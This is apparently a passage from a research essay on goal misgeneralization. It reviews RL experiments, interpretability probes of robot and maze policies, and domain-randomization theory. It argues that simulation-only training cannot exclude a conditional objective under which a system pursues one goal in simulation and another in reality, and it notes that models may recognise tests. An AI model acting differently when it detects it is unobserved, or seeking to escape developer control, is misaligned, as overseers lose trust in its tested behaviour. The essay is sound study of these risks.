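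So none of these cases shows a goal that was confined to a simulator, but that is not strong evidence that such goals are rare. Engineers notice an exploit because it produces strange movements or scores that are too good, so they would probably miss an odd goal that changed neither the movements nor the scores.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that distinguish between goals an agent might have learned. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The character earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

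The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 program-generated levels with varied layouts. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Going right had earned full reward in training, and it was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

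"Go right" is itself ambiguous, because in ordinary levels it coincides with "go to the end wall". The team therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward to guide the policy's learning. Its estimates were highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy and the critic had thus learned to track different features, neither of which was the coin, which makes it harder to speak of a single learned objective for the whole system.

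When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably at test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm. When they let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later collected it wherever it was.

### Mazes, keys and chests

The same researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes whose layout changed but whose cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable place to look.

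In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no help. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent generalized wrongly if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but correctly if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The reward in training was equally consistent with both goals.

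The keys-and-chests game is different because no two features coincided perfectly. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one on each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest, as if keys were valuable in themselves.

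This result is a reason for caution about the wall-sliding agents. Sliding looks like a mere means partly because it became impossible in the real room. The other agent's tendency to gather more keys than it could use became visible only when keys were still available at test and more plentiful than in training.

The game shows the keys already collected as small pictures in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. The simulator's records contained no key there, so on these occasions, at least, the agent was responding to the look of a key rather than to an entry in those records.

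Shah and colleagues did roughly the opposite with CoinRun. They made the coin invisible but left it in the level, where touching it still gave a reward. The agent trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same as when the coin was visible, so the few coins it collected were probably ones it had bumped into on the way. In both games the policy sees only the screen, so a table entry that doesn't affect the picture cannot guide its behaviour. One could still defend the state-entry reading by saying that the objective is about the entry while the entry's appearance guides the behaviour, but then the entry doesn't help explain what the agent does.

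The shared-feature reading is less helpful than one might hope. If only the look of a key carries over from simulation, a picture of a key in the real world may satisfy the learned objective as well as a real key would.

### Separating a wrong goal from a lost skill

To call any of this a wrong goal, one needs a way to tell it from mere incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes:

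p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

In the upper line, R runs over possible goals, η(R) is the prior probability of each goal, and p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would take the path τ. In the lower line, d runs over "devices", fixed rules that give a response to each observation without pursuing a goal. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy earns little reward in the new setting but the agent explanation fits its paths better, on average, than the device explanation.

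The team checked the definition on artificial paths in a small grid. For paths that headed to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them, the same as for paths to the goal's true location. The probability was about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random and followed a memorized route only when they happened to cross it.

The test can distinguish purposeful from aimless behaviour, but not between goals that lead to the same moves, as the state-entry and shared-feature readings do. The calculation also requires a list of candidate goals in advance, and the researchers concede that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

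Shah and colleagues use a broader definition, which applies to any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if a little further training or prompting would quickly get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it already does that task well without any such tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting,

1. the model is capable of what the intended goal requires,
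2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Condition 1 excludes systems that have lost the necessary skill. The definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, so it fits the behavioural sense of the word.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. Earlier researchers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. Often an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow. At test, Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, skilfully avoiding obstacles, and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it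 had the information needed to detect the problem. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

A learned goal can also be partly wrong. In a small grid game, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so shields were nearly always useful. When these agents played episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did not ignore apples altogether, so their behaviour fell between "collect shields only when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields".

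We can now sort the cases by whether the capability carried over and whether the behaviour still fitted the intended goal.

| | Behaviour fits the intended goal | Behaviour does not fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability carries over | Cube-turning hand with full randomization; CoinRun after training with some moved coins; monster game after training on 100-step episodes | CoinRun after training with a fixed coin; mouse trained with cheese in the corner; keys and chests; sphere agent with a misleading partner; monster game after training on 25-step episodes (in part) |
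| Capability does not carry over | Wall-sliding agents on routes where they needed to slide (tentatively) | Sphere agent with its view upside down; cube-turning hand without randomization |

The lower row is much less certain than the upper one. The two cases at the bottom right are there only because their behaviour achieved nothing. The wall-sliding agents are on the left because they kept reaching goals whenever the route allowed it. The yellow gem can't be placed in the table until someone decides what the line was meant to represent.

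### A feature can carry over and still be the wrong one

All of these experiments ran both training and testing in simulators, so they do not directly compare simulation with reality. They matter for sim-to-real transfer because of what they imply about a successful trial.

Suppose engineers put the policy trained to find cheese in a robot mouse and built a real maze with cheese in the upper right corner. If the robot could handle real camera images, it would run to the cheese, and the trial would count as a zero-shot success. But the feature that carried over would be the corner. Premise 4, that the objective attaches to a shared feature, would hold because real and simulated mazes both have corners, but an observer who concluded that the robot was seeking cheese would still be wrong.

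The same doubt applies to the cube-turning hand. The actual angle between cube and target and the measured angle are both present in simulation and on the physical robot. The experimenters never deliberately made the two differ to test which one the policy would reduce.

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong feature even when its training is varied. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in almost everything, but the coin was always at the end. Domain randomization has the same limit because it separates only the features that engineers vary. More layouts, textures or friction values would not have taught the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level.

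### Which of the coinciding features wins

If several features fit the reward equally well, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Follow-up studies of the maze with coloured shapes suggest that this can depend on small details.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. They attribute the agents' apparent preference for colour to detecting the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and they consider the choice of channel arbitrary. Retraining the same way with a different random seed could change the preference.

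Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Twelve agents had one training stage, and the other 96 had a second stage in which the goal object could differ. The researchers then put every agent into mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape mattered more than colour in most cases, so the 89% for the yellow gem does not reflect a general bias towards colour in such networks.

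The choices were also fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right about 90% of the time. Training had not required the agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, so this result gives some support to premise 2, that the behaviour is directed at something. But a network that merely steers towards whatever most resembles its old target would also choose consistently.

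The agent also remained attracted to features of the first goal object after the second training stage, even when those features were irrelevant to the new task. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to it, and the agent learned to value the new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences, so full knowledge of the last training environment and its reward is not enough to determine an agent's objective.

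### How far broader training repairs the goal

There is good evidence that these failures come from training that was too narrow, and that they disappear when training covers more situations. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. In the monster game, agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters during training, and they then behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The researchers who built the sphere-visiting agent have suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

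The amount of variation needed depends on the task, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an unintended goal required different behaviour. With ordinary domain randomization, the agents pursued the unintended goal until such levels made up about 10% of training in a keys-and-chests game and in a maze where the cheese was normally in a corner. About 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese normally lay on a dish.

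Rare counterexamples may fail to correct a goal. Suppose that reaching the cheese is worth 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner still averages about 0.99. Correcting the error would add only about 0.01, so the training signal for changing the policy is weak, and a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never remove the error.

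Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that seek out such levels. For each level they define regret as

regret = (best achievable reward) − (reward the policy gets)

A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. The training program stores levels with high estimated regret and makes the agent practise on them more often. In the corner-cheese maze, every version of the method produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the levels in the underlying mix were informative. The most advanced version also made small edits to its stored levels and calculated the best achievable reward exactly. It succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

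Real tasks seldom allow the best achievable reward to be calculated exactly. When the level-editing version had to estimate this reward in the keys-and-chests game, it did worse than plain randomization, apparently because it misidentified the levels on which the agent could do better.

Another possible remedy is to change the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) first trained a mouse with the cheese near one corner, then showed examples of its behaviour to the language model GPT-4. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 recognized that nothing in training distinguished the cheese from its location. The researchers next ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its routes. They built a new reward from these comparisons and used it to continue training in the original mazes.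 This improved the mouse's behaviour at test for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place. A better reward can't correct a policy in training situations where the right and wrong goals lead to the same actions.

Some writers hope to extend the approach to language models. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognize forks. If the network has been trained on forks with three and five tines, it will probably recognize one with four, but a wooden fork with two tines is much further from its training examples. The essay proposes training models on high-stakes decisions in many contexts, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. It presents this as one useful measure among several and notes that little research has tested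 it directly.

### What variation inside a simulator cannot separate

In each successful repair, the training included at least some situations in which the intended goal and its rival required different behavior, or a procedure that could create such situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and add that their approach may not apply if no such situation is available before the system goes into use. When they removed all informative levels from the mix, the level-editing method still worked if its edits could produce new ones.

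People also have to think of the right feature to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty, because many features stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurant tables when it should have learned to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers. They also caution that many known examples were built to fail, so they are little evidence of how often goals go wrong in practice.

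If a policy is trained only in simulation, every training episode takes place in a simulator. The training data therefore cannot separate "turn the cube" from "turn the cube in a simulator" the way moving the coin separated the coin from the end of the level. Realistic rendering does not remove the problem, since even a perfectly rendered episode is simulated.

Whether a learned objective is restricted to simulators matters little for the cube-turning hand, which probably could not tell simulation from reality. If a system can tell them apart, its designers cannot directly train that restriction in or out by varying the simulator.

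## What measurements inside trained networks show

Whether a policy can tell simulation from reality depends on the information in its network, which its behaviour reveals only indirectly. Two robot hands might make the same movements even if only one of their networks contains an estimate of the cube's size. Researchers can look for such estimates in a network's activations, the numbers it computes from each input. The results matter most for the conditional reading, because a policy can switch between objectives only if something in its network differs between simulation and reality.

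### Reading a network and editing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from another network's activations. They run the network many times, record its activations, label each record with the true value of the quantity, and fit the probe to these examples. They then check the probe's predictions on new runs.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Each layer of the agent's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. One probe predicts from these whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never), and computes

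score_k = w_k · g

where g stands for the 32 numbers. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. A second probe does the same for the agent's own steps.

A probe might compute the answer itself from raw information that the network merely passes along. To check for this, the team trained similar probes on the agent's input instead of its memory. These did far worse, so the agent's network must have done most of the computation.

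A network may compute a quantity that a probe can read but that has no effect on what the network does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives an example from vision-language-action models. Probes recovered the models' grounding, roughly the link between an instruction and the scene, with over 99% accuracy, so the study located the fault in the later steps that lead to action.

An intervention tests for use by changing the activations and observing the behaviour. Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weights for this, adding them to the memory of chosen squares:

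g′ = g + w_k

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the "never" weights along the short route and, at the start of the long one, the weights for a direction. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then walked the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, compared with 28 to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% with random vectors.

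This is much stronger evidence than being able to read a quantity from the network, since editing a mere correlate of the agent's plans would not redirect it so reliably. But interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that edits often push activations outside their natural range, which can trigger normally inactive pathways and still produce the behaviour the researchers expected. The effect of an edit also depends heavily on its strength and on the layer, according to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

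### Ignoring the conditions or inferring them

A policy can cope with a randomized simulator through either invariance or adaptation. An invariant policy uses one behavior that works under all the simulated conditions. A walking robot, for example, might take short, careful steps on every floor. An adaptive policy infers the current conditions from recent experience and adjusts, so the robot would shorten its steps only after its feet begin to slip.

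An invariant policy and an adaptive policy could both pass a hardware trial, but only the adaptive policy has any estimate of its surroundings that a conditional objective could depend on.

### The memory of the Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI trained its Rubik's Cube policy under increasingly wide randomization. The policy had a memory but received no direct information about settings such as gravity or the cube's mass. Akkaya and colleagues tested in simulation whether it inferred them. They ran the policy in environments with different settings and trained probes to predict from its memory whether the cube's size, the cube's mass, gravity, and the length of a time step were each above or below average. Guessing would be right about half the time.

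At the start of a run, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, their accuracy rose to over 80% for its size but was only 50 to 60% for its mass. The policy for the plain cube stored more information about mass. The team suggests this is because that policy tosses the cube around, while the Rubik's Cube policy turns its cube more deliberately and needs less information about its weight.

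A finer probe predicted which of eight equal ranges the cube's size fell in. Its uncertainty began at 3 bits, equivalent to eight equally likely ranges, and fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, equivalent to a little more than four. It levelled off at about 2 bits, so the memory never held a precise measurement.

The team also probed four plain-cube policies trained with different amounts of randomization. Probe accuracy for cube size rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83% for the one with the widest. Wider ranges seem to encourage adaptation, but the policies with wider ranges had generally also trained for longer.

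To test whether the adjustment affected performance, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4 seconds. These averages include only trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement does not come from difficult environments dropping out of the sample.

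| Change during the run | What followed |
|---|---|
| Wiping the policy's memory | Flips slowed down and then recovered; failures stayed close to zero |
| Drawing new physics settings | Flips slowed down and then recovered; failures were more common than after a wipe |
| Disabling a random joint | Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never quite matched that of runs with a broken joint from the start |

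The failures after a change of physics are consistent with the policy still acting on estimates of the old conditions. The incomplete recovery from a broken joint may mean that the memory had become harder to revise, or only that the runs that began with a broken joint had more time to adjust.

Together, these results are good evidence that the policy adapts, but weaker evidence that it uses any particular estimate, because the only direct intervention on the memory erased all of it. A more specific test would edit the memory so that a large cube registered as a small one, then check whether the fingers closed too far.

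Observations of the physical hand are consistent with this, though the team did not quantify them. The hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, or after it had been stuck on one face for a while and its memory had recorded several seconds of an almost motionless cube.

In all these tests, the policy adjusted its technique but kept the same target. The probes also decoded physical settings, not whether the run was simulated.

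### Legged robots that infer the ground

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built this kind of inference into a walking controller. The title stands for rapid motor adaptation. Training takes place in simulation and has two stages:

1. An encoder compresses 17 numbers that describe the conditions, including friction, payload and motor strength, into a code z of eight numbers. A policy chooses each action from the robot's state, its previous action and z. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
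2. Since nobody can supply the 17 numbers on a real hillside, a second network learns to estimate z from the robot's last half second of states and actions. This is the adaptation module, and its training minimizes the squared difference between its estimate and the true z.

The module can do this because the same command to a joint produces a different movement when the floor is slippery or the load is heavy. On the robot, the module updates the code ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

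The team compared several controllers in simulation, under conditions that went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed during each run.

| Controller | Information about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True code from the simulator | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | Code estimated from the last half second | 73.5% |
| Plain domain randomization | None | 62.4% |
| Explicit identification | Estimate of the 17 numbers themselves | 56.5% |
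| Rapid motor adaptation, module off | No updated code | 52.1% |

The module recovered about nine tenths of the difference in score between having no updated code and having the true one. Plain randomization, which comes closest to pure invariance, scored between the module and having no updated code. Kumar and colleagues attribute its lower score to overly conservative behaviour.

Without further training, the controller took a physical four-legged robot across sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It managed stairs in 70% of trials, although its simulated training included none. In another test, the robot crossed an oiled plastic sheet with its feet covered in plastic, and succeeded in 90% of runs. In one run that the team examined closely, two of the eight numbers shifted when the feet began to slip, and they stayed shifted after the robot regained its gait.

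This is a fairly clear case of an internal variable carrying over from a simulator to the real world. Training fitted the code to settings in the simulator's table, and the code also responded to real oil. Switching off the module made the robot perform much worse on hardware, so the controller was using the code.

It is less clear what the code tracks. Kumar and colleagues point out that it need not describe the conditions correctly as long as it leads to the right action, and explicit estimates of friction and mass worked less well. The two numbers might track friction or only a need to push harder, and the successful transfer is consistent with both. As with the hand, adaptation changed how the robot walked, while the aim of moving forward stayed fixed.

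### Networks that separate simulated from real input

Cotraining mixes simulated and real demonstrations in one training run, so a policy has examples from which it could learn to tell the two apart. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm this way to push a T-shaped object into a target position, using images from two cameras. The robot succeeded in 10 of 20 trials when trained on 50 real demonstrations alone, and in 19 of 20 with the best policy that also learned from simulated demonstrations.

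The team then trained probes on four cotrained policies to classify each input as simulated or real. Just after the network had encoded the images, the probes were right 100% of the time for all four policies. At the final activation, they were right 74.2%, 84%, 89% and 93% of the time. Later layers can lose information about the input but cannot add any, so much of the distinction survived through to the final activation.

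Wei and colleagues conclude that high-performing policies learn to distinguish the two domains. The probes alone don't establish this, because the team reports results for only four policies and doesn't compare them with weak ones. In a better test, the team used a second simulator in place of reality so that they could remove differences in appearance and physics separately. Making the two environments look the same raised the success rate when their physics matched but lowered it when their physics differed. In the latter case, adding an explicit label for the environment restored the success rate. Distinguishing the domains therefore seems to help because different physics require different movements.

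Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain how a network can share knowledge between domains and still keep them apart. In their analysis, the influence of the real demonstrations on a possible action is

weight = w·p_real / (w·p_real + (1 − w)·p_sim)

where w is the share of training given to real data. The terms p_real and p_sim measure how closely the action, together with the network's encoding of the current observation, matches the demonstrations from each domain.

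If the network encodes simulated and real scenes very differently, p_sim is close to zero on the real robot and the weight is close to 1, so the simulated data contribute almost nothing. If it encodes them identically, it cannot distinguish the domains, and its output shifts between the actions suited to each. Cotraining works best in between, where the encodings are similar enough for the robot to use what was learned in simulation but different enough for the network to adjust it for the real world. In experiments on three manipulation tasks, success generally rose as the encodings became more alike, but where the network could no longer distinguish the domains, greater similarity was associated with lower success.

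Evidence that a network encodes simulated and real mugs in almost the same way would not be enough to establish the shared-feature reading, on which any objective about mugs covers both. The same network may also carry a usable label for the domain, simulated or real, and the objective could depend on that label.

One of Wei and colleagues' variations came close to training a conditional objective. In the first simulator, the demonstrations pushed the object to a spot up to 10 centimetres from the target used in the stand-in for reality, so the right destination depended on the environment. Larger offsets reduced success in the stand-in, where the object had to end up within 1.5 centimetres of the target. The score covers only the stand-in. Running the policies in the first simulator too, to see whether they pushed the object to the other spot, would have tested directly whether they had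 learned a separate destination for each environment.

### Targets inside the cheese-maze network

Cotrained robots normally use the distinction between simulation and reality to choose different movements towards the same goal. A conditional objective would change the goal itself, so it matters whether networks contain anything that works like a goal and whether context can switch it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the simulated mice that had learned to find cheese near the upper right corner. During this mouse's training, the cheese was somewhere in a region of five by five squares.

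Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby. The team infers that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. One could also describe it as having a single set of preferences in which nearby cheese outweighs the corner.

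About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, each of which roughly maps the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point where the routes parted in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected the mouse's choices mainly through the information they carried about the cheese's location.

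When the researchers set just one of 32,768 activations to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation, though this didn't work for every location. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the route to a chosen square. Averaged over all reachable squares in small mazes, this was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network probably contains other cheese-tracking parts that the team did not find.

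In the edited runs, the mouse went to places where the simulator's table listed no cheese. A defender of the state-entry reading could reply that the edit gave the mouse a false belief about the entry.

The same reply weakens the claim that the edit changed a goal. A mouse that runs to a convincing image of cheese projected in the wrong place still wants cheese. Mini and colleagues found that another edit, which subtracted the difference between activity with and without cheese, often made the network behave as though it had not perceived the cheese. The 11 channels may represent where the cheese is more than what the mouse is after. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate the two in a language model. It decodes the model's map of a grid world from its activations and judges the model's moves by that map, because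 an agent with a mistaken map can miss its goal while still pursuing it.

The Sokoban agent provides better evidence of something like a goal in the internal sense. Its decoded plans usually connected boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving, and the agent sometimes appeared to drop a route that would not work. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. That comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' requirement for an optimizer, and it supports premise 2, that the behaviour is directed at something. But the probes decoded the agent's planned moves, not the standard by which it judged them. The agent also received the board as a table of symbols, so its success cannot show whether its objective is about boxes or about entries in that table.

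In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used similar edits to activations to change the behaviour of one model in simulation and of another model on a real robot arm. Because the models were different, the results don't show whether one internal feature has the same effect in both settings.

### What a conditional objective would need

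A conditional objective needs a signal that differs between simulation and reality, and a target that depends on that signal. The cotrained robots had such a signal and acted on it. The maze network went to different places depending on context, although nobody had rewarded it for switching. A policy that can infer which environment it is in has the information a conditional objective would need, but this does not show that it has such an objective. The signal helped the cotrained robots because the physics differed between simulation and reality, and nothing in their usual training favored a different goal on the real table.

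Training only in simulation would not penalize a system for depending on an internal signal that it is in a simulation, since that signal would never change. A system that has already learned about simulators from other data could have the signal from the start, as language models that recognise tests seem to. Researchers could edit the signal inside the network to see whether the system changes its target or only its technique.

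## What theory says transfer can and cannot establish

Measurements inside a network apply only to that network, whereas a theorem can cover every policy that a given kind of training would produce, as long as its assumptions hold. Some theorems concern how well policies trained under domain randomization perform on hardware. Others concern how much an observer can learn about a system's rewards from its behaviour, and these explain why success on hardware does not settle what objective a policy has learned.

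### Domain randomization as a hidden choice of world

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models the simulator as a set of N Markov decision processes. At each step of a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The N processes share their states, actions and rewards and differ only in P. For example, the cube in a task might be slippery in one process and rough in another. At the start of every episode, the software draws one process at random and hides the choice from the agent, which is why the model is called a latent Markov decision process.

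Let V_M(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in process M. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average:

π_DR = argmax_π (1/N) Σ_M V_M(π)

The analysis supposes that training finds this policy exactly. If M\* is the process that describes the real world and π\* is the best policy for it, the sim-to-real gap is

Gap(π) = V_M\*(π\*) − V_M\*(π)

The main result for a finite set of simulators is

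Gap(π_DR) = O( D √(N³ H log(NH)) )

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and O(·) leaves out a constant factor. D is the diameter, the average time an agent taking the best route needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect.

The largest possible gap is H, so a bound that grows roughly with √H is informative for long tasks. Making the task four times as long roughly doubles the bound, which halves the bound on the loss per step. When every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the bound grows only with powers of log H. Chen and colleagues prove that, without that condition, every policy has a gap of order √H in at least one case.

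The diameter has to be finite, or the gap can grow in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues consider a finite diameter a reasonable assumption for many robot tasks, since an arm can usually get back to any earlier position. The assumption is less reasonable for the cube, which stays on the floor once the hand has dropped it.

### Why memory matters

The proof shows what a policy has to do to transfer well. For simulators that differ clearly, it constructs a reference policy that works as follows:

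1. Go to situations where the candidate processes predict different results.
2. Discard the candidates that the observed results make unlikely.
3. When one candidate remains, follow the best policy for it until the episode ends.

This policy loses reward mainly while it is testing. Suppose its shortfall is at most C in each of the N processes, for a total of at most NC. The policy π_DR has the best average, so its shortfalls also add up to at most NC. None of them is negative, so even if the whole sum fell on the real world, π_DR's gap there would be at most NC.

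A policy without memory cannot carry out these steps because it cannot store the results of its tests. If a slippery cube and a rough one require different actions, the policy still has to respond to both in the same way and may keep losing reward at every step. This fits the hardware results, where policies with memory achieved several times as many rotations as those without.

### The assumption that the real world is one of the simulators

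The bound requires M\* to be one of the N processes, though the learner need not know which one. Theorists call this condition realizability. Engineers aim for it but cannot guarantee it, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as the purpose of domain randomization.

The assumption is strictly false for the cube-turning hand, because no setting of friction or mass gives the simulated hand the real one's tendons and soft fingertips. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the hand's success, although it may describe an idealized version of it.

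When settings vary continuously, the chance of drawing exactly the real values is zero, so the corresponding theorem uses the probability that a random draw lands close to them. Its bound divides by that probability. If there are ten independent settings and "close" means within the right tenth of each range, the probability is one in ten billion, and the bound exceeds H for any realistic task. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) make essentially this criticism in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*.

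They analyse systems that follow linear equations:

x_{h+1} = A x_h + B u_h + w_h

y_h = C x_h + z_h

The vector x is the hidden physical state, u is the action, and w and z are random noise. The policy sees only y, just as a robot sees only its sensor readings. Each simulator has its own matrices A, B and C. Hu and colleagues also replace domain randomization with robust adversarial training, which minimizes the largest shortfall over all the simulators instead of the average. Under conditions that keep the system stable, the gap grows with √H, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. The result covers continuous control with noisy sensors, but the dynamics of fingers making and breaking contact with a cube are far from linear. Hu and colleagues also keep the realizability assumption, which they say they need to make the problem tractable.

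The guarantee can fail even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real world. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer, constructs such a case, in which the randomized policy breaks a safety limit in the real world. The policy has to choose between two actions, and domain randomization selects the one that earns more reward, whatever the mix of simulators. In the real world, that action's expected cost exceeds the permitted budget, and only the other action is safe.

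Engineers can improve their chances by using real data to choose the simulator's settings. In offline domain randomization, they record transitions on the real system and fit a distribution over settings to the recordings before training begins. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) prove in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* that the fitted distribution converges to the true settings as the recordings accumulate. This again requires the real world to be in the family, and it also requires informative recordings. If the cube never slips during recording, the data may be consistent with several friction values, and the estimate then converges only to a set of settings that fit equally well. If the real world is outside the family, the estimate converges to whichever settings make the recordings most likely.

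Chen's and Hu's theorems bound return or cost, and the main theorems on offline randomization concern simulator settings. None of these theorems includes a learned objective, so two policies that take the same actions have the same sim-to-real gap even if their learned objectives differ.

### Why randomization cannot exclude a conditional objective

Take any objective A, such as turning the cube to its target, and any other objective B. A conditional objective C is then

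C = A in a simulated episode, B in a real one

Because no simulated setting is real, a policy that pursues A and an equally skilled policy that pursues C act the same way in every training episode and earn the same average reward. Widening the range of simulated settings only adds episodes in which they act the same way.

This does no harm under realizability, when the real world behaves exactly like one of the simulators. The policy then receives inputs it could also have received in training, so the B half of its objective never has any effect.

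But the protection holds only under the assumption, and it disappears once some cue in the inputs differs between simulation and reality, because training does not constrain how the policy responds to that cue. The cotrained robots readily found such cues, and a capable system that acts in the world for long enough will probably encounter something its simulator never produced.

Equal rewards do not make A and C equally likely. Anyone who tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour also has to choose between objectives that fit the behaviour equally well.

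### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. For a finite set of states, their condition says that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

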